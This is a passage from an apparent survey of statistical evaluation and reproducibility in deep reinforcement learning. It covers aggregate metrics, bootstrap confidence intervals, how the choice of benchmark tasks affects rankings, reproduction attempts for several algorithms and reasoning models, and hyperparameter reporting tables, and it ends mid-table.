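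A's lead on the mean comes from a single run. If the run that scored 8.0 had scored 0.8, like A's other run on that task, A's mean would have been 0.68. The median depends only on the middle scores when tasks are ranked. On 57 games, an agent that scores zero on 28 can have the same median as an agent that scores just below the median on those 28.

The IQM leaves out the worst quarter of scores, which often come from the hardest tasks. If both of A's runs on task 1 improved to 0.4, its IQM would still be 0.60. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM as the main metric, but suggest the average of the bottom quarter for anyone interested in the hardest tasks. That average is 0.10 for A and 0.50 for B.

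Exceeding the target doesn't reduce the optimality gap any further, so A's 2.0 and 8.0 count the same. If no score can exceed 1, as on the DeepMind Control Suite, the gap is 1 minus the mean. The probability of improvement depends on how often an algorithm wins, not by how much, so one that is reliably 1% better on every task gets the same value as one that is reliably twice as good.

### Performance profiles

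A *performance profile* avoids choosing a single number. For each threshold τ, it shows the share of all runs that score above τ:

F(τ) = (1/MN) × (number of scores xₘₙ greater than τ)

| Threshold τ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 50% | 63% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 13% | 0% |

Researchers plot F(τ), the fraction of runs that score above τ, as a curve that falls as τ rises. Algorithm B's curve is higher at low thresholds and algorithm A's is higher above about 1, so B more often reaches a modest score and A more often reaches a high one. If one curve is above the other everywhere, the mean, the interquartile mean (IQM) and the optimality gap all favour the same algorithm. For scores that are never negative, the area under the curve equals the mean score.

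Bellemare and colleagues plotted the share of games whose average score exceeds each threshold. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to plot the share of individual runs. With N runs on each of M games, one outlier run can then move the curve by at most 1/MN, whereas averaging a few noisy runs first gives a biased estimate of the underlying distribution. In their comparison of agents trained for 200 million frames, IQN, a relative of DQN, looked better than Rainbow at thresholds of at least twice the human score, but worse at lower thresholds.

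### The stratified bootstrap

An aggregate metric needs a confidence interval, since a second set of runs would give a different value. The *stratified bootstrap* extends the resampling method for a single task:

1. On task 1, draw N scores at random from that task's N runs, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Do the same on every other task, so that each task again has N scores.
3. Calculate the metric from all the drawn scores.
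4. Repeat many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000) and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

The bootstrap is called "stratified" because it resamples runs separately within each task. If it drew from all tasks together, some resamples would contain too many runs from easy games and too few from hard ones.

In the invented example, the 95% interval for the mean is 0.48 to 2.68 for A and 0.70 to 0.90 for B. A's mean is almost twice B's, but the data are compatible with A being worse. Two runs per task are also too few for an accurate interval.

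Bootstrap confidence intervals are more reliable for scores pooled across tasks than for scores on a single task. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training DER 200 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games, drawing 10,000 small sets of runs, and counting how often the 95% interval contained the value from all 200 runs. With ten runs per game, the intervals for both the median and the IQM contained it roughly 95% of the time, but with three runs they were too narrow. For the average score on a single game, even 30 runs were often too few.

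The interval estimates how much the combined score would vary if the team repeated the same experiment on the same tasks. It doesn't account for the choice of tasks, flaws in the evaluation protocol, or an unlucky choice of hyperparameters.

### One hundred runs on Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to test how reliable published results were on Atari 100k, where papers usually compared medians from a few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games and scored each run over 100 test episodes. The algorithms were DER, DrQ and CURL; OTR, another version of Rainbow retuned for short training; and SPR, which also trains the network to predict its own future internal features. They also ran a variant of DrQ with standard test settings, which brought the main study to 15,600 runs of three to five hours each.

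They then drew as many runs as each original paper had used: five for DER, OTR and DrQ, ten for SPR and 20 for CURL. They repeated the draw 100,000 times to see how much the median would vary if the original teams had repeated their work. Several published medians were far above or below the average median across these draws. The published figures put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better algorithm.

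Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on Atari 100k need closer to 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assumed were plenty. They also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, it took about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Even with 100 runs each, the medians of SPR and an unaltered copy could differ by 20%.

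Medians from few runs are also biased, so averaging the medians from many small experiments would not give the true median. Suppose an agent always scores 0.1 on one game and 1 on another, and scores 0 or 0.8 with equal probability on a third. Its true averages are 0.1, 1 and 0.4, so the true median is 0.4. With one run per game, the median is 0.1 or 0.8 with equal probability, which averages 0.45.

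SPR's expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from its expected median with 100 runs. This bias was about a third of SPR's average gain of 0.08 over DrQ, tested with standard settings. The bias matters more because its size and direction varied between algorithms. The IQM had far less bias. With three runs instead of 100, SPR's expected IQM changed by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

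The IQM also had much narrower intervals than the median and needed fewer runs to detect an improvement. This is a good argument for preferring it to the median on Atari, where scores have long tails. But the ordinary mean is more precise than the IQM when scores follow a bell curve.

The difference in median scores between SPR and DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed that SPR was better. Differences in scoring protocol also caused errors, since CURL's apparent lead over DER depended on a more generous protocol.

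### Claimed improvements on other benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using the original teams' runs where they could get them. Eight of the nine had been reported to beat at least one of the others. Agarwal's team resampled the runs 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten, and the intervals for their mean scores overlapped heavily.

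M-IQN, an extension of IQN, was reported to have a higher median score than a version of Rainbow on full-length Atari training, but the two algorithms' intervals also overlapped. These results show that the claims lacked support, though some may still be true.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports the probability of improvement on Procgen for pairs of algorithms in which one had been claimed to beat the other, using ten runs on each of 16 games. For several of these pairs, the probability was only 50 to 70%. UCB-DrAC, which automatically selects ways of distorting the training images, had only a 40 to 50% probability of beating PLR, which chooses which game levels to train on.

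A probability of improvement of 60% means that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the old one 60% of the time, not that the claim has a 60% chance of being true. Two equally good algorithms would score 50%, and a real gain of half a standard deviation on every task gives about 64%. With ten runs on 16 tasks, chance alone would typically move the figure only about three points from 50%, so 60% would be fairly strong evidence of a small improvement. The Procgen results therefore suggest that many gains were modest, and a few claims, such as that UCB-DrAC improves on PLR, had no support.

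### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

More runs do not help if the result depends on which tasks a team includes. Omi and colleagues measured this dependence with the JumpStart results on 57 robot and maze datasets, where the best algorithm overall was ACT (action chunking with transformers), which learns by imitation and predicts several actions at a time. They drew 2,000 random subsets of the datasets at each of several sizes and counted how often a different algorithm came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap.

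| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

Benchmarks of ten or 12 datasets are ordinary. The original paper on the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return and the history so far, used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for its robot experiments. Omi and colleagues searched their random subsets and found one with 12 datasets on which ACT won clearly, one with ten on which the decision transformer did, and another with 12 on which BCQ did. A team that wanted a particular winner could choose a respectable-looking benchmark that produced it.

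The table probably understates how often the winner would change on new tasks, because each subset is drawn from the full suite it is compared with. A subset of 25 makes up 44% of that suite, so a benchmark of 25 unrelated datasets would probably produce a different winner more often. Some of the changes matter little in practice, though, since the leading algorithms often had similar scores.

The rankings also depend on where the recorded behaviour came from. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by source, such as human operators, scripted controllers or agents trained by reinforcement learning. Rankings from different groups agreed poorly, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. BCQ came first on the scripted data, and the decision transformer came first on data from cloned policies. ACT's overall win therefore partly reflects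 the mix of datasets in the suite, 32 of which came from trained agents.

Researchers can include some of this uncertainty by resampling the tasks as well as the runs. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on Atari and got much wider intervals. The method treats the benchmark as a random sample from a larger set of tasks, which is a strong assumption for a few dozen games from one console. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a critique of benchmark design with the Hopper task as its example, recommends that researchers establish what their benchmarks represent before drawing general conclusions from them.

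### Small subsets that predict the full score

Choosing tasks systematically can also save compute. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for a small set of Atari games that predicts an agent's median score over all 57. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and converted each normalised score x (in percent) to log₁₀(1 + max(0, x)) to keep very high scores from dominating. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a linear formula to predict the median, then kept the set with the lowest prediction error.

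| Subset | Games | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 27.4% |
| Atari-3 | Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | Atari-3 plus Double Dunk and Q*bert | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | Atari-5 plus five others | 7.2% |
| Games from the original DQN paper | Seven | 38.9% |

Atari-5 predicts a median of 225% for Rainbow and 1,817% for Agent57, compared with published medians of 227% and 1,975% in the Atari-5 data. Its five well-chosen games predicted the median much better than the seven in the DQN paper, so the choice of games matters more than their number.

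A subset score misses any improvement confined to games the subset leaves out. Aitchison and colleagues show that a weighted sum with no negative weights never reverses the order of two algorithms when one is as good or better on every game. In most real comparisons, however, each algorithm is better on some games, so this guarantee does not apply, and an error of 10% is larger than many published gains.

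The quoted errors are probably also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best of about 3.8 million possible sets of five games from 56 using data from only 62 algorithms. This is the same selection bias that affects hyperparameter tuning, although the team reduced it by testing each formula on algorithms left out of the fit. Atari-5 inherits the weaknesses of the median, and its predictions may become less accurate if researchers start developing agents on those five games.

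### Ranks and Elo ratings

Ranking the algorithms on each task and averaging the ranks avoids normalisation. In the invented example, B has the higher average score on tasks 1 and 2 and A on tasks 3 and 4, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Suppose a third algorithm, C, scores between A and B on tasks 1 and 2 and comes last on tasks 3 and 4. A's ranks become 3, 3, 1 and 1, an average of 2.0, while B's are 1, 1, 2 and 2, still an average of 1.5. B is now ahead, although A's and B's scores have not changed.

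Elo ratings, originally designed for chess, turn win rates into points. A player rated d points above another has an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). When the ratings are applied to algorithms, each task counts as a match. B beats A in 69% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 137 points.

For two algorithms, the difference in Elo ratings is the probability of improvement on another scale. With more algorithms, Elo can combine many pairwise results and estimate how two algorithms compare even if nobody has compared them directly. But it discards the size of each win, and adding tasks that suit one algorithm raises its rating. It also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

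### Objections to the IQM

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* objects that the trimming in the interquartile mean (IQM) conceals rare catastrophic runs, such as the roughly 5% of DQN runs that fail on PuddleWorld. On a single task, up to a quarter of an algorithm's runs can fail completely without any of them being included in the IQM. According to the paper, the IQM is better suited to collections of environments, where the lowest scores often come from hard tasks.

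The scores that the IQM drops can still matter. *SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents seek out unfamiliar situations, compares several exploration methods in simulated mazes. One version of its method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. Those failures lowered the median, which is the middle of the per-task average scores, while the IQM trimmed them away. The paper presents this as a reason to use the IQM, since it describes typical performance. However, the collapses matter more to someone who has to train one agent on a hard maze.

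Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the mean because it includes the worst runs. They also question giving every task the same weight, because a favourable mix of tasks can put an algorithm first. They instead use weights from an imaginary game in which one player chooses algorithms to get a high score and the other chooses task weights to keep it low. In the invented example, the second player would put all the weight on task 1, where both algorithms do worst, and B would win by 0.5 to 0.1. These weights prevent an algorithm from winning through easy tasks alone, but they make the result more uncertain and heavily dependent on a few tasks.

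### Is ranking algorithms worth the cost?

Jordan and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can rank algorithms reliably with any practical amount of computation. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks to get nearly exact averages. They drew samples of 10 to 1,000 runs and checked the bootstrap intervals. With equal weights, the intervals became reliable only at about 50 to 100 runs per task, and they advise against trusting them with fewer than 100. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

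Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs are enough, but they checked one algorithm's interval at a time, using fixed reference scores. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once and normalised each score by the other algorithms' estimated averages, which adds noise. They also corrected for 112 comparisons, so each interval needed a confidence level of about 99.96%, and ten runs give very little information about such extreme values. Ten runs may therefore be enough to estimate one algorithm's IQM, but not to rank eight similar algorithms reliably.

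Castro objects that aggregate scores hide what researchers most need to know. The best settings and training lengths differ between games, so an overall ranking gives little information about when or why an algorithm works. Castro recommends analysing each game separately and looking for patterns in where the gains occur. However, results for single games are much noisier, and comparing algorithms on 57 games separately will produce some false differences. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the trade-off with five algorithms and ten runs per environment. The algorithms' intervals overlapped on individual environments, but a clearer order emerged after pooling 60 runs from several environments. The guide still discourages ranking algorithms, because a few benchmarks cannot show which is generally better.

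Jordan and colleagues propose more *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In one example, they compared exploration methods in a small grid of rooms and measured how close each agent's policy came to optimal from every starting position. Methods that restarted the agent in rarely visited places improved the policy across more of the grid than a plain agent did. Ranking the methods by return from the usual starting point would not have revealed this. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from a 2022 conference, 91% included benchmark comparisons and 35% included scientific testing.

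A controlled experiment can explain a gain, but someone choosing an algorithm also needs to know how large the gain is on realistic tasks, so there is a good argument for running both kinds of evaluation.

### Use of the tools in 2025 and 2026

Agarwal and colleagues released their methods as a free Python library, *rliable*. Several recent papers use the library or its metrics, though not always as intended.

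*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on modified games, uses rliable to report IQMs with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. It first averages the variants of each game, so that games with more variants do not count more. It also states that the bootstrap makes no assumptions about the distribution of scores, but the method does assume that the observed runs resemble the whole distribution. *SUN* follows the recommendations more fully by reporting the mean, median, IQM, optimality gap and probability of improvement, along with the scores for each maze, which let readers find the collapsed runs.

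JumpStart reports the interquartile mean (IQM) and optimality gap, but it first averages the best quarter of each algorithm's trials on each dataset. Its IQM therefore drops whole datasets, whereas the version from Agarwal and colleagues drops individual runs. Both are legitimate, but their scores aren't directly comparable. ANO also uses the IQM, but using a robust metric doesn't make its tiny lead on the robot tasks meaningful.

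Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025) still use the median human-normalised score in *Hadamax Encoding*, which presents a new network design for Atari agents. They compute it over 57 games from five seeds and describe this as best practice. They report an 80% gain over PQN, a simplified and faster relative of DQN, and noise in the median is unlikely to explain a gain that large. Their comparison with Rainbow is weaker because they took its scores from the original Rainbow paper, which had one run per game.

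Kooi and colleagues also report the change in score for each game. Scores improved by more than 100% on at least 17 games and fell by more than 50% on only one. These results show how widely the gain applies better than the median does. They also tested the design with another algorithm on Atari-10, training for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. The design raised the score by about 70%, but Aitchison and colleagues fitted the Atari-10 formula to published results, and its accuracy for such short training is unknown.

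## Attempts to reproduce published results

The choice of runs, code, hyperparameters, evaluation protocol and averaging method can each distort a score, and papers rarely give enough detail to show which did. The most direct check is to repeat the experiment, but this seldom settles the matter at once, because a team that gets a different score still has to find out why.

### Conflicting scores for TRPO and DDPG

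In 2017, Islam and colleagues compared their own TRPO scores on Half-Cheetah with those other teams had reported. Most sources gave only the maximum average return. The table orders the scores by training length. The papers on the Q-Prop and IPG algorithms used TRPO as a baseline.

| Source | Training episodes | Maximum average return |
|---|---|---|
| IPG paper | 10,000 | 2889 |
| Original TRPO code, evaluated on OpenAI Gym | about 12,500 | 4855 |
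| Rerun, 500 iterations | about 12,500 | 3981 |
| Rerun, 1,000 iterations | about 25,000 | 4361 |
| Q-Prop paper | 30,000 | 4734 |
| Rerun, 2,500 iterations | about 62,500 | 4889 |
| Rerun, 5,000 iterations | about 125,000 | 5197 |

Training length explains some of the spread. The rerun gained 380 points between 12,500 and 25,000 episodes, about a fifth of the 1,845-point gap between the IPG and Q-Prop papers. But the original code scored 874 points more than the rerun after the same number of episodes, which training length cannot explain. The rerun, which used rllab's TRPO, needed five times as much training to match the original code's score.

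Shixiang Gu was the first author of both the IPG and Q-Prop papers, so different laboratories don't explain why their figures differ. Network size probably matters. Islam and colleagues got their best results on Half-Cheetah with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, which neither paper had used for its baselines. But the Q-Prop paper reported a higher TRPO score than the rerun reached after 25,000 episodes, so a weak network can't fully explain the difference.

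The gap for DDPG was larger, even though the rerun used the Q-Prop team's own DDPG code. The Q-Prop paper reported a maximum of 7490 on Half-Cheetah. Islam and colleagues, using five runs and the best settings they had found, reached 4029 after 25,000 episodes and 4461 after 125,000. On Hopper, the paper reported 2604, while the rerun reached only 1642, even with longer training.

Nobody has explained this gap. The published training length is unclear, because the comparison lists both one million steps and 30,000 episodes for Q-Prop's DDPG. Together, those figures would mean about 33 steps per episode on a task where an episode normally lasts 1,000.

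### Offline algorithms in new code

Offline learning should be easier to reproduce, since everyone can train on the same data. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reimplemented a set of offline algorithms, each in a single file, and trained them on 30 D4RL datasets with four seeds, keeping to the original papers' settings as far as they could.

CQL was the hardest algorithm to reproduce. Its published settings scored below the published results on most tasks, and it needed retuning for each group of tasks. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, CQL needed five hidden layers in the networks that estimate action values, but that depth made it perform worse on other tasks. The table shows average scores after retuning, on D4RL's scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

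| Datasets | Behaviour cloning | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo running and hopping (9) | 50.4 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| Maze2D, steering a ball (3) | 1.1 | 33.7 | 46.2 |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 | 50.7 | 57.2 |
| Adroit, a robot hand (12) | 48.2 | 1.5 | 53.4 |
| All 30 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 61.9 |

Over all 30 datasets, CQL did no better than behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. This is due entirely to the 12 datasets from the Adroit robot hand. On the other 18, CQL averages about 62 and behaviour cloning 31. A paper could therefore present CQL as a strong baseline or as a failure, depending on whether it left out Adroit or included it.

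The choice of neural network framework may explain part of the Adroit result. Tarasov and colleagues wrote their versions in PyTorch, while the reference versions of CQL and IQL used JAX. They report that settings copied from the JAX code sometimes did much worse in PyTorch, as with IQL on Hopper and CQL on Adroit. A baseline can therefore be too weak even when a team copies every published setting correctly.

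CQL also did badly in JumpStart, finishing last of ten algorithms on the robot and maze datasets after a search of up to 200 trials per dataset. It came third of five on Atari. Omi and colleagues suspected their own code, so they ran the original CQL repository with three seeds, changing only what was needed to load the Minari datasets and build the matching environments. They used the original recommended settings or those for the most similar dataset, and tried a few other published configurations when these failed. They left out the PointMaze tasks, for which the CQL paper gave no results or tuning advice.

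The original code scored about as well as their own tuned version, so they consider a simple coding error unlikely. This is reasonable, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but it doesn't explain why CQL was so weak. On the smallest AntMaze layout, JumpStart's CQL scored 0.01 on a scale where 1 matches the source of the data, whereas the CORL version scored 93 out of 100 on D4RL's dataset for the same layout. The two scales differ, but not nearly enough to account for the gap.

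Two explanations remain plausible. The first is that Minari's datasets are newly generated and not identical to D4RL's, and CQL may perform worse on them. The second is that JumpStart's search varied the number of value networks in CQL but not their depth, which CORL had found decisive on AntMaze. The second explanation is weaker, because the original code, run with its developers' advice, did no better. Running the original code on the original D4RL data as well would have helped to show whether the problem lay in the new data or the published scores.

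### A hyperbolic agent that lost its advantage

Hyperbolic space is a curved geometry whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so it suits anything that branches like a tree, including the possible futures of a game. In 2023, Cetin and colleagues gave PPO a hyperbolic final stage and added a stabilising method, S-RYM, because training was otherwise erratic.

Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) built on this agent in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* but "struggled to reproduce" its results. They trained it on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps and tested it on levels that included unseen ones. The interquartile mean of its normalised test scores was 0.27, against 0.26 for an ordinary PPO agent and 0.41 for their own agent, Hyper++. It beat ordinary PPO on only seven of the 16 games, though sometimes by a wide margin, such as 11.9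 against 3.6 on BigFish.

They name three likely causes: the earlier code did not set random seeds, their own program used different routines for the hyperbolic mathematics, and they ran different versions of PyTorch and Python. Their test procedure also differed slightly.

Missing seeds are the least convincing of these explanations, because an improvement that holds on average should also appear with new seeds. If it doesn't, the original runs may have been lucky, which is a different problem from unseeded code.

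The mathematical routines are a more likely cause. In the 2023 agent's version of hyperbolic space, one formula in the training update divides by (1 − c‖x‖²)², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre and c sets the curvature. This quantity approaches zero near the edge of the space, so small differences in rounding or in safety limits can cause large differences in the update. Klein and colleagues did not test any of the possible causes separately, for example by running the old routines inside their new program.

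Their paper also shows how much such scores can vary within one team's results. It gives two interquartile means for Hyper++ on the training levels, 0.55 and 0.51, apparently from separate runs. That difference is four times the gap between S-RYM and ordinary PPO. Another reason for caution is that the team was proposing a replacement for S-RYM. Hyper++ also had a final layer of 64 units, while the S-RYM agent had one of 32, so the new ideas were not the only difference between them.

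### Language models retested under one protocol

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics by rewarding correct answers. In early 2025 many small teams released models trained this way, and each team chose its own test settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences. Some teams averaged over 64 attempts at each problem and others made one. Limits on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (word pieces). The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, ranged from 0 to 0.7.

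They downloaded the released models and tested them all with the same software on the same type of GPU, without retraining any. The "seeds" in this study therefore control only the random choices a finished model makes while writing its answers.

Most of the models started from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), each with 30 problems. The ± is the standard deviation over ten seeds.

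| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. The Open-RS1 figures for 2024 give a Welch interval of about −5 to +5 points for the improvement, which excludes a gain of ten points but not one of three or four.

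DeepScaleR's improvement held up in both years and was the only one the study judged robust. FastCuRL did nearly as well in 2024, but its lead shrank from 7.6 points that year to 4.7 in 2025.

The study's treatment of noise is slightly too harsh. One of its main charts shows the improvements falling inside the range of scores that R1-Distill produces from seed to seed. That comparison is right for a team that tests each model once, but with ten seeds per model, the uncertainty about each average is only about a third of that spread. For example, the study counts STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, but the model's lead in 2024 gives p ≈ 0.02 under Welch's test. With this many models and benchmarks, one such result could easily be luck, and the lead almost vanished in 2025.

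The study also ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one Open-RS model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between them. With ten seeds per cluster, chance alone would typically produce a spread of four or five points, so the hardware effect is probably real but smaller than 8 points.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a model without such preparation. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model trained on text and mathematics, solved 64.3% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition questions. After reinforcement learning, three versions from different teams solved between 76.5% and 79.4%, gains far larger than the noise. The model's developers had also released a version tuned to follow instructions, which solved 82.9%. A paper that compared its model only with the base version would therefore show a real gain but omit a stronger alternative.

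Some gains were specific to one test. LIMR, one of those three versions, raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%. On AIME 2025 it scored 7.8%, slightly below the base model's 8.7%. The study interprets such cases as overfitting. The loss of LIMR's lead over the base model is good evidence of this, but the fall in its score is weak evidence because most of the models scored lower on the 2025 problems.

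The retest also examined "diversity collapse", which earlier work had reported: training makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent collapse, but their figures support a milder version of the finding. The three tested models that had undergone reinforcement learning gained an average of 3.2 points across three benchmarks with one attempt, and about zero with five or ten. The training seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, without adding many new ones.

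These results, and the study's conclusion that reliable training recipes were lacking, apply only to small public models from early 2025. The study also evaluates the models more than the methods, because it tests each recipe only through the training run its developers released. Feng and colleagues found that 20 runs of one recipe each solved between 34% and 49% of their puzzles, so a second run of Open-RS might do better than the released model, and a second run of DeepScaleR might do worse.

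### Sorting the causes

Five kinds of cause account for most of the gaps between published and rerun scores. Each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unsuitable settings | CQL on most D4RL tasks | Run the original code with the exact settings behind the published score |
| Different code or software | IQL on Hopper, moved from JAX to PyTorch | Run both programs with the same settings, data and seeds |
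| Different test rules | CURL and DER on Atari 100k | Score the same trained agents under both sets of rules |
| Too few runs | OTR and DER on Atari 100k | Add runs to both algorithms without changing anything else |
| No real gain | Possibly Open-RS | Run enough fresh trials to exclude an improvement of the published size |

The Atari 100k cases are the clearest, because Agarwal and colleagues had the computing time to change one thing at a time. Hundal and colleagues did the same for PPO libraries when they traced a gap on Atlantis to a time limit. Most of the other cases have several possible causes and no experiment that separates them. Teams usually rerun a baseline to get on with their own method, and stop investigating once they have a usable number.

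"No real gain" is the hardest cause to establish. A rerun that finds nothing may have used the wrong settings or too few trials, and the original team can always point to a detail that the new team missed. Released models and code leave much less room for that objection. The Open-RS retest is fairly persuasive because it used the original team's models and the same testing library, LightEval. It does not show where the original gain came from. The starting model may have scored unusually low, or the trained model unusually high.

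### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The share of failures among the reruns above is not a reliable estimate of how often published results fail to reproduce, because people tend to rerun work that they doubt or hope to beat. Failed reruns may also be easier to find, since some get their own paper or appendix, while successful ones usually appear only as a row in a table of baselines.

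Published reruns overstate the failure rate if researchers write up failures more often than successes. Suppose 20 of 100 papers would fail a careful rerun. If researchers write up 16 of the 20 failures but only eight of the 80 successes, two thirds of the published reruns will be failures, although the true rate is one in five. Reruns are also biased towards offline datasets, small models and short benchmarks because these are cheaper to run.

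The number of failed reproductions also depends on what counts as a failure. The CQL scores from CORL were lower than the published ones, but CQL still beat behaviour cloning on three of the four groups of tasks. The hyperbolic agent's average advantage nearly disappeared, but it kept an advantage on BigFish. Both would be failures by a strict standard, but neither would be if the idea only had to help on some tasks.

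Organised efforts remove some of these biases. In the ML Reproducibility Challenge, volunteers test the main claims of a published paper and write up what they find, which gives successful reruns a place to appear. The volunteers still choose the papers, so they will tend to favour those with available code and modest computing needs.

The retest of language models is closer to a survey, because it applied one procedure to many models from the same period. Six of the projects it tested had applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill models, not counting one that aimed at shorter answers. The retest found a robust gain in one, modest gains in two and no significant gain in three. That is a poor record, but six projects is a very small sample, and all of them had released their models, which teams with weaker results may be less willing to do.

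A reliable estimate of how often published results fail to reproduce would need a random sample of papers, a definition of failure fixed in advance, and publication of every outcome. Even then, if 15 of 50 papers failed, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 17% to 43%. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated that five runs of Rainbow on 57 Atari games take 1,425 GPU-days. At that rate, reproducing 50 Atari papers would take more than 70,000 GPU-days, excluding baselines. Retesting released agents would take a small fraction of that compute and would catch scoring errors, but it can't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good agent.

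## Hyperparameter tables, code release and checklists

Some of the failed reruns in the previous section stalled on missing details, such as how long DDPG was trained in the Q-Prop paper. The original authors can often supply what a paper leaves out. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. His success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. The gap is very large, even if it overstates the value of the missing details because authors who trust their results are more willing to help.

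### A model table for one PPO experiment

Suppose a team compares PPO with TRPO on Half-Cheetah. To reproduce the PPO runs, a reader needs the information below. The settings are common defaults for PPO on simulated robots, and the software versions and number of runs are examples.

| Part | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Clipping limit 0.2; discount factor 0.99; advantage-estimation λ 0.95; 2,048 steps per update; 10 passes over each batch; minibatches of 64; value-loss weight 0.5, with value clipping; no bonus for randomness | Programs called PPO differ in all of these |
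| Network | Separate policy and value networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units; orthogonal initial weights | Settings that suit a small network can fail on a large one |
| Optimiser | Adam; learning rate 0.0003, falling linearly to 0; epsilon 10⁻⁵; gradient norm capped at 0.5 | Library defaults differ |
| Preprocessing | Observations rescaled by their running mean and standard deviation; rewards divided by the running standard deviation of their discounted sum; both clipped at ±10 | These steps can affect scores as much as the update rule |
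| Environment | HalfCheetah-v4; Gymnasium 0.29.1; MuJoCo 2.3.3; 1,000-step limit, treated as a time-out | A new version can be a different task |
| Training length | 1 million steps | Rankings can change with longer training |
| Evaluation protocol | Final policy only; 100 test episodes; no random exploration; undiscounted raw return | Reporting the best evaluation inflates the score |
| Runs | 20, with seeds 100 to 119, none dropped; mean with a 95% t interval | Readers can judge precision and selection |

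McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, tested how much a single hyperparameter can affect results. They trained PPO to defend a simulated computer network, first with a library's default settings and then with a different learning rate, discount factor or clipping limit, using 20 runs for each version. Changing one setting produced very different scores after 2.5 million steps. Two versions were still improving at that point, so a different training length would also have changed the comparison.

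A name and version number are enough to identify Half-Cheetah. If a team builds its own environment, the paper has to describe what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, when an episode ends and how the reward is calculated. McFadden and colleagues retrained a published agent that searches for web vulnerabilities after splitting some merged observations, which raised the number of observations from 47 to 53. The share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. With 20 runs of each version and wide intervals, that gain could be chance (t is about 1.2), but a team working from a vague description could easily make bigger changes without noticing.

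Papers most often omit the tuning. For the same invented experiment, a full account would add these rows:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Search space | Learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 on a log scale; clipping limit from 0.1 to 0.3; randomness bonus from 0 to 0.01; everything else fixed |
| Number of trials | 50 random configurations, five runs each |
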